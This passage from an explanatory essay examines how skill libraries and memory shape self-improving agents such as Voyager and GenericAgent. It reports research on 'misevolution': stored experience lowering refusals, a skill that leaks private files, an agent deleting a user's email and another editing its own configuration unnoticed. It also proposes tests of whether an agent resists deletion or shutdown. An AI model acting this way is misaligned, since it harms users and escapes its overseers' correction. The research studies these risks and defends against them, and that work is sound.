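Even the order of a list might have some effect. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents spent three hours in Minecraft trying to build a thriving civilization. The agents had a directory of one another's names, and a hierarchy formed in the same order. Ada, the first agent listed, became the leader in practice, and others messaged it for approval. The directory was meant to help agents find one another, but it also affected which of them made plans. Several models in Molinaro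 and colleagues' potion game likewise favored whatever came first on the menu. Researchers could shuffle Voyager's list of completed tasks to test whether its order affects the next proposal.

The published comparisons of Voyager with and without its skill library do not measure whether the library affects which tasks the agent chooses. They report how many different items the agent found and how quickly it made tools, and two agents that chose quite different tasks could have the same results. A better test would swap the libraries of two runs while leaving their inventories, locations and task lists unchanged. If the library affects task choice only through which tasks succeed or fail, the next proposal should hardly change, and differences should build up over later tasks. Swapping the task lists instead should change the proposals immediately.

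### A library that helps pick the next task

GenericAgent, a general-purpose agent from April 2026, has a much shorter route from library to task. It works with files, web pages and a computer's command line, and stores what it learns as written procedures and scripts. It sorts these into a "skill tree" with categories such as web automation and data processing, and counts how often it uses each skill. In one mode, a timer starts an exploration session without a request from the user, by default every six minutes. If the agent has no exploration tasks waiting, it draws up a list by giving each candidate task $t$ a score:

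$$S(t) = 0.3\,B(t) + 0.2\,D(t) + 0.3\,U(t) + 0.2\,I(t)$$

$B$ stands for breadth and favors categories that contain few skills. $D$ stands for depth and favors improving skills the agent uses often. The language model estimates $U$, the task's practical value, and $I$, how innovative it is, on a scale from 1 to 10. Breadth and depth come from the skill tree:

$$B(t) = 10 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n_c}{\bar{n} + 1}\right), \qquad D(t) = 10 \times \frac{u(t)}{u_{\max} + 1}$$

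Here $n_c$ is the number of skills in the task's category and $\bar{n}$ is the average number per category. The agent has used the skill in question $u(t)$ times and its most-used skill $u_{\max}$ times. Half of the total weight therefore depends on the library and half on the model's judgment.

In an invented example, an agent has skills in five categories, with an average of four per category. Web automation has eight skills and data processing has two. The agent has used its main web skill nine times, more than any other, and its main data skill once. It is considering improving one of these two skills, and the model gives both tasks a 6 for value and a 5 for innovation.

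| Task | Breadth | Depth | Score | Score with the weights for breadth and depth exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the web skill | 0 | 9 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Improve the data skill | 6 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

This agent would rank data processing slightly above web automation. A second copy with the same model and prompts, but with the figures for the two categories reversed, would favor web automation. The library influences both agents' preferences even if neither has yet succeeded or failed at a task.

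As the last column of the table shows, the designers' choice of weights determines whether an agent's history pushes it toward gaps in its abilities or toward its habits. If depth had the larger weight, each copy would return to what it already did most. The designers also require the list to cover at least four categories, so an agent can't spend a whole round of exploration on the one it favors.

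The weights can change with use. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the weight of the factor that contributed most to the score falls by 10%. If a task scored below 5 and the agent used the skill more than five times, the corresponding weight rises by 10%. A user who often asks for spreadsheets could therefore influence what the agent explores when it has no requests. GenericAgent's developers consider this mechanism preliminary and do not yet have long-term data showing that it works.

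GenericAgent's history thus has a definite effect on its choices, but through a formula that people wrote, as with Kanitscheider and colleagues' learning-progress rule. A library can make two copies of an agent diverge without giving either an aim that its designers did not provide. Voyager has no formula for weighing completed tasks. GPT-4 determines how much they count, within the prompt's rules, which makes the library's effect harder to predict.

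### Whether agents use what they store

A stored program is unlikely to affect what the agent does later if the agent never uses it again. Agents clearly do reuse some programs, such as Voyager's program for making a furnace and the staircase program in Su and colleagues' experiment. Counting calls would miss some reuse, because GPT-4 receives the source code of a stored program and can learn from it or copy part of it without calling the program.

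Stored procedures are most likely to help when an agent repeats the same task. GenericAgent's developers ran it on the same task five times in a row, using the model GPT-5.4, and compared it with three other agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw. GenericAgent's running time and the amount of text it processed fell substantially from run to run, while the other agents' figures stayed fairly steady. This is good evidence that storing experience can save effort on repeated work, but it is little evidence about how agents choose new work.

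Voyager's prompt discourages repetition, so a stored skill will seldom match the next task exactly. Reuse depends on whether later tasks need the skill as a step. Many tasks on the way to better equipment require making sticks or a furnace, but very few require catching a pufferfish. In a library of a hundred programs, a handful from early in the run might therefore account for most of the library's effect on what the agent does. These would mainly help the agent progress along the tech tree, which the game and the prompt already favor.

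Li cites SkillFlow-Bench, a test in which agents discover, repair, reuse and maintain skills over a sequence of tasks, and reports that agents can use skills often without benefiting much from them. The same could happen in Voyager. Once the library has five programs, the search can always fill the five places in the prompt, even if none of the programs suits the task. GPT-4 might then build its code around a poor match because it is in the prompt, and the library would change the agent's behavior without making it more capable.

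GenericAgent's use counts could strengthen this tendency. Counts never fall, and the agent is more likely to spend time improving a skill with a high count, which may lead it to use that skill more. A skill it first adopted by chance could therefore influence its exploration long afterward. The breadth term works against this only between categories, so a skill with a high count keeps its advantage over others in the same category.

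### What happens as a library grows

Li's survey of 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, finds that retrieval can get worse as a skill library grows if the agent searches all its skills as a single collection. Voyager uses this "flat" retrieval. Wang and colleagues found that its search usually put the relevant skill in the top five results, but their libraries were small.

A larger library can make it harder for the agent to find the program it needs. As a rough calculation, suppose each other program has a 1% chance of matching a search better than the right one. With 150 other programs, an average of 1.5 will match better, and the right one will be among the top five results about 98% of the time. With 1,500, the average rises to 15, and the right one will be in the top five less than 1% of the time. Searches in real libraries would probably work better than this, because a program for dyeing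 wool is unlikely to match a search for how to make a furnace. Near-duplicate programs could make them work worse.

If Voyager's library had five or six programs for mining different amounts of cobblestone, for example, a search prompted by a missing furnace could return only those. GPT-4 would then have to write the furnace code again, even though the library already had a working program. If it failed four times, the task would go on the failed list, which could steer later proposals away from something the agent had already learned to do.

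Libraries also go out of date as tasks, tools and models change, which Li gives as a reason to study them over time. For example, a Voyager agent that tried to craft a copper sword before Minecraft's copper update would have recorded the task as too hard. If the same run continued in the new version, that entry would still make GPT-4 less likely to propose the sword, even though the agent could now make it. Nothing in Voyager's loop would prompt it to check the entry again.

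Designers can merge duplicates, remove old skills or reorganize the collection to deal with these problems. Li also lists reranking as a way of changing a library. In an agent like Voyager, a different ranking would put different programs in the model's prompt even if the collection stayed the same. GenericAgent keeps only a short index of the kinds of knowledge it has in the model's prompt, and opens a full procedure when it needs one. This should keep the prompt short as the library grows. It also means the prompt always includes an outline of the agent's abilities, which Voyager's task proposer does not have.

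Maintaining the skill library can also change what an agent does next. In the GenericAgent example, suppose someone finds that the eight web skills are really three, with several copies of each, and merges the copies. The average falls to three skills per category. Web automation now gets a breadth score of 2.5 and data processing gets 5, which brings their totals to 5.35 and 4.5. The agent would switch from improving its data skill to improving its web skill, even though its abilities had not changed. People still have to do this cleanup by hand in GenericAgent, so whoever maintains the skill tree has some control over what the agent explores, perhaps without realizing it.

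Most research would not detect an effect of stored skills on what an agent does next. Li notes that benchmarks often report only an agent's final performance, not how its library developed. Two agents with the same final score may have reached it in very different ways. To study this effect, researchers would need to publish the tasks in order, the skills available at each point and the skills the agent used.

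### Potatoes after an explosion

Written notes can influence an agent more directly than programs. In September 2026, the evaluation company Vals AI used Twitch to stream OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra playing Minecraft. The run lasted 141 hours according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* and *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. PC Guru's Hungarian report *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) gives 21 hours but reproduces two of Vals AI's posts about what happened.

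In those posts, Vals AI says the agent set up a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes, monsters that live in the Nether, and collected six blaze rods. It then found a warped forest, killed at least six Endermen and collected three pearls. Rods and pearls are the materials for Eyes of Ender. Vals AI wrote that the agent had gone further than any earlier AI system, although the four Gemini agents that killed the dragon have since gone much further.

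The agent put its valuables in a chest at its camp and placed its bed beside it. A creeper, a monster that explodes near players, destroyed both. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent died in the explosion, but according to the Vals AI post it quotes, the agent discovered the loss later. Players who die return to the last bed they slept in, so without its bed the agent would have reappeared at the world's starting point.

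For several hours afterward, the agent did little except farm potatoes, even though viewers urged it to resume the adventure. IT之家 reports that the agent repeatedly reminded itself to carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also mistook sugar cane for a creeper, and later reminded itself that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane.

These reminders contain no procedure that the agent can run, so they are not skills. They are closer to standing instructions written by the agent itself. Voyager cannot add a rule to its task proposer's prompt, however badly a task goes. If GPT-6 Astra's reminders stayed in its prompt, the agent was partly directing its own later behavior, which gives some support to the view that such agents can set goals for themselves. The support is limited because the reminders cover only how to keep valuables safe, not what the valuables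 are for.

They also don't explain why the agent kept farming potatoes. An agent that has decided to carry its belongings can still go looking for more blaze rods. Its blaze farm was presumably intact, since blazes live in the Nether and the creeper exploded at the camp. Other explanations are at least as plausible. The agent may have needed food before another expedition, or become more cautious because it no longer had a bed. It may also have kept farming because its recent history was full of farming, much as the agents in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* sometimes carried on after their task description had disappeared.

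Press reports offered a more dramatic explanation. Tom's Hardware called the agent "apparently sad and defeated", and IT之家 referred to post-traumatic paranoia, though it added that researchers had not settled whether the behavior imitated emotion or was a decline in performance after a setback. PC Guru joked about depression in its headline but told readers that the model was not depressed or traumatized. The reminder about sugar cane is poor evidence of trauma, because an agent that has mistaken a plant for a monster has a practical reason to write down the difference.

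Judging by other runs, notes and setbacks probably don't generally have this effect. GPT-6 Astra did better in Su and colleagues' tests when it could keep files, and the Gemini agents kept working toward the dragon despite repeated deaths. The Gemini agents had a clear goal and teammates who could recover lost items, which may have helped.

Vals AI's run had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the notes from the effect of losing the items. Researchers could do so by saving the world just after such an explosion and restarting it many times, giving the agent its notes in only half of the runs. If the agent kept growing potatoes on the farm only when it had the notes, the notes would be the cause; if it did so with or without them, the cause would more likely be the model or its situation.

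## Errors and harmful skills that persist in the library

A mistake that an agent stores can keep affecting it long afterward. Voyager can store a faulty program because its critic checks the agent's state after the program runs, not what the program did.

### How a useless program passes

Suppose an agent is told to kill a zombie when it is already carrying rotten flesh, which the critic accepts as proof of a kill. GPT-4 writes a program that searches for "Zombie", but the game's code uses "zombie", so the search can never succeed. The program explores for a minute, posts a message that it found nothing, and ends without an error. The critic receives neither the message nor the earlier inventory, so it approves the program because the agent has the flesh.

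GPT-3.5 then describes the program from its code alone, so the description will say that it finds and kills a zombie. When a later task calls for three zombies, the search returns this program and GPT-4 calls it three times. The agent wanders for three minutes and kills nothing. One piece of flesh is no longer enough, so the critic advises killing more zombies, which doesn't reveal the spelling mistake. If GPT-4 keeps calling the stored program, the task goes on the failed list. If the agent happens to be carrying three pieces of flesh, the library gains a second useless program.

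The signs the critic uses to check for eating and planting are also unreliable. An agent with a full hunger bar may never have been hungry, and any village farm has wheat and farmland, whether or not the agent planted anything.

One of the library programs that Wang and colleagues print, mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0, searches for blocks of cobbled deepslate, a dark stone. The rock underground is plain deepslate, which becomes cobbled only when a player mines it, so the program has nothing to find outside a few buried structures. It also reports that it has mined ten blocks whether or not it has. The program may have passed the check for entering the library because the agent was probably already carrying the stone from earlier digging.

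The printed program for making planks has a subtler bug. It first checks which kind of log the agent has. If the agent has none, the program mines one but doesn't repeat the check, so it tries to craft planks from an undefined kind of wood and fails with an error. The program works only if the agent already has a log, as it presumably did when the critic approved it. Bugs like this may help explain why Voyager lost abilities in Shi and colleagues' tests even though its programs stayed the same.

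Comparing the inventory before and after each attempt would reveal the problems with the zombie and deepslate programs. Running each new program again from an empty inventory would also reveal the problem with the planks program, but would require an extra run for every skill.

### How a working program fails

The critic can also reject valid evidence of success, as it did with string from a spider the agent had beaten. Sometimes a success leaves no evidence. A zombie drops between zero and two pieces of rotten flesh, so an agent can kill one and get no item that proves it.

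Because Voyager allows four attempts at each task, chance errors by the critic are much more likely to let in a bad program than to keep out a good one. Suppose the critic is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, and each error is independent. Voyager loses a working program only if the critic rejects it four times in a row, but it stores a useless one if the critic slips once in four attempts:

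$$0.1^4 = 0.0001 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$$

The critic's errors are correlated across attempts because it runs at a temperature of 0. If it rejects spider string as evidence of a killed spider once, it will probably do so on all four attempts. Even then, Voyager may retry the failed task later, but it is unlikely to return to a task on the completed list.

### Memory and safety outside Minecraft

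In a single-player game, a bad skill mostly wastes time, but the effects can be worse in agents that write software or deal with customers. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to harm. One agent in the study, built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and saved the strategies it had learned. Before this it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. With the strategies in its prompt and the model's weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded in getting harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

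Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent had a history of past actions and the ratings they earned. In one, a medical agent offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. Agents chose such actions in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the history. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so the figure measures how easily a misleading record can sway an agent, not how often such records arise. One did arise in a simulation of 100 rounds with customers, where the agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Its unsafe responses then rose sharply because the rating had misled it, as rotten flesh can mislead Voyager's critic.

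Their experiment with tools is closest to a skill library. Agents wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive designed to write to the system's password file. Across 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the tool itself was flawed. In the others the tool was sound, but the agent used it without the checks the new situation required, so testing the tool alone would not have prevented the harm. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 technical report, has since included memory and tools in its tests for misevolution.

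Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that even harmless experience can make agents less safe. They let agents build a memory from ordinary web and household tasks, then gave them harmful ones. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser tasks without the memory and 51% with it. When the researchers replaced the memory with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so prompt length did not cause the increase. They attribute it to memories that record how to complete tasks but never when to refuse. Adding refusals to the memory made agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. Voyager's library is similarly one-sided because it contains only programs that the critic judged successful.

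In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks a coding agent for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address and has the agent save it in its skill library as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs the leaking script again. Their tests alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session, where only the skill library carried over. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-learning method stored unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

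When Mao and colleagues removed the harmful tasks from the agents' experience, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' result because the two groups measured different things. Harmless experience seems to make agents more willing to carry out a harmful request, but it seldom leads them to do harm without being asked.

Voyager has no malicious users, but a sound skill can still become harmful in a new setting. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) includes Voyager in a discussion of how stored skills can lose the context and constraints under which an agent learned them. Voyager's mining function, for example, finds blocks by name, so a program that gathers oak logs from trees in the wilderness could take apart someone's cabin in a shared world. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that individually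 safe tools can be dangerous in combination. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) states that "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence," and Voyager's published results measure how well the agent plays without testing for these risks.

### Creativity against control

Some researchers think that open-ended systems, which keep producing new things without a fixed goal, need their own safety research. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the creativity of such systems is in tension with control over them. Designers of an open-ended search usually reward something indirect, such as novelty or survival, and hope that it leads to something valuable, whereas designers of a classifier can reward accuracy itself. The resulting agents may also develop drives that match neither the reward nor what the designers hoped for.

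Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study and share anything, so it may also invent new weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which could greatly slow progress. They write that it is unclear how to get the most benefit with the least risk. Voyager's designers made a similar compromise on a small scale, since their rules against building and trading make the agent easier to check but rule out much of the game.

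Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, think the risks need attention before anyone deploys such systems widely. By their definition, an open-ended system will always go on to produce things that are harder to predict from what an observer knows now. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer at time $t$ expects from a product $A$, and $\epsilon$ the most harm that is acceptable. A safety check made at time $t$ fails if

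$$R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \quad \text{but} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon, \qquad t < t' < t^*$$

The formula defines a failure in which a system's next products may be acceptable but later ones are not. It doesn't show how common such failures are. For evidence, Sheth and colleagues cite reports about OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's email after its memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask first. Another added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks.

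Voyager is less exposed to both failures because its program resends the designers' rules with every call and doesn't have GPT-4 edit them. Minecraft also has a limited number of items, so Voyager fits the definition of endless novelty only loosely.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) also warns of dangers, especially once open-ended systems act in the real world, but is more hopeful about existing remedies. It treats open-ended search as an ambitious form of exploration, so methods that keep reinforcement-learning agents safe while they explore might also apply. Sheth and colleagues doubt that existing methods will be enough, since most assume a fixed objective and a system that changes little after testing.

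### Whether people can check the library

Errors in Voyager's skills are relatively easy to correct because the skills are short programs that people can read. Anyone who knows JavaScript can find the bug in the planks program in a few minutes and fix it by moving one check. A person can also take the critic's place, as Wang and colleagues arranged for building tasks, and would notice that no zombie had died. Changes to a model's weights are harder to correct. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

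Having a person read every program is practical for a library of Voyager's size. A run can produce at most 160 programs, which one person could read in about 13 hours at five minutes each. Checking for dangerous combinations would take far longer, because those programs form 12,720 possible pairs. Public collections are much larger. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gathered more than a million open-source skills in *SkillsVote*. At one minute each, reading them would take a person about eight years of full-time work.

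Harmful skills can also look legitimate. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate how legitimate each unsafe skill would seem to a reviewer, and several skill-learning methods averaged about 4 out of 5. Using models as reviewers helps only partly. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the copies into tools. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time. When told to assess safety first, it refused 69% of the time.

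Reading a skill doesn't show how it will behave in every situation. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* describes skills as only partly verifiable before use. It also lists Voyager's check as a unit test. That term normally means code that tests a program against a known correct result, but Voyager uses a language model to judge the agent's inventory.

### Testing and retiring skills

Several proposals from 2026 would make it harder for a skill to enter a library or stay there. SkillsVote divides each run into subtasks, checks the evidence that each one succeeded, and determines whether the result came from the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. Only a success that contains a reusable discovery can change the library. A similar check in Voyager could search the run's record for a kill, and would reject the useless zombie program.

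SkillsVote improved performance by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points in all six comparisons with agents that had no skills. But a run that causes harm can still count as a success. When Mao and colleagues tested SkillsVote with Claude Code as the agent, it caused harm in 18.7% of tasks in the new session.

The paper's own method, SafeEvolve, also screens skills for danger. A language model scores each new skill for risk and flags the unsafe parts, which a second step can delete or narrow. The agent then ranks skills by usefulness minus risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve records a mark against every skill retrieved for it, and it retires skills that collect too many marks. A gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, tests each repaired skill on harmless tasks and quarantines doubtful ones, which can later return. The table gives results for the new session, averaged over two skill-learning methods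 with OpenClaw as the agent.

| Safeguard | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Ordinary quality control, which used no information about safety, accounted for most of the reduction in harm. Adding a screen for risk cut harm further, from 8% to 4%, a difference of six tasks out of 150, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. Designers who care mainly about performance therefore have a reason to prune their libraries, but they may not accept the drop in completed tasks for the further reduction in harm.

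Voyager could keep a similar count of failures for each skill. It would be difficult to tell which skill caused a failure, because the prompt usually contains five skills and GPT-4 may use none of them. Removing a skill could also break every program that calls it. Shao and colleagues recommend recording all changes and keeping earlier versions known to be safe, so that people can undo a bad update.

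### Whether Voyager protects itself or its library

An agent that resisted shutdown or guarded its skills against deletion would be much harder to correct. Ecoffet and colleagues say safety researchers need to establish, among other things, that an agent is indifferent to being turned off. Wang and colleagues report no sign that Voyager tried to prolong a run or guard its library.

That silence is weak evidence, because Voyager had almost no occasion to do either. Death cost it nothing, and its rules forbade shelters. The task proposer's prompt does not mention that the run will end or that anyone might delete a skill, and the library consists of files outside the game, which mining and crafting cannot protect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Voyager has a drive to protect itself, and that such a drive would have shown itself in only 5% of cases under these conditions. Seeing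 no sign of it should lower the estimate only slightly:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.095$$

Evidence for such a drive is no stronger. Voyager made armor and cooked food, as a cautious player would, but its prompt includes instructions for GPT-4 to seek better equipment and to suggest putting on any better armor in the inventory.

A fair test would make death a setback, lift the ban on shelters and tell the task proposer that someone will delete the library at a certain time. The agent would also need a harmless way to prevent this, such as moving the files. Even if it moved them, it might be protecting the library only because it helps with discovery. Researchers could check by offering it a better library in exchange for its own. An agent that cared only about discovery should accept, so repeated refusals would be some evidence that it valued its own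 skills for their own sake.
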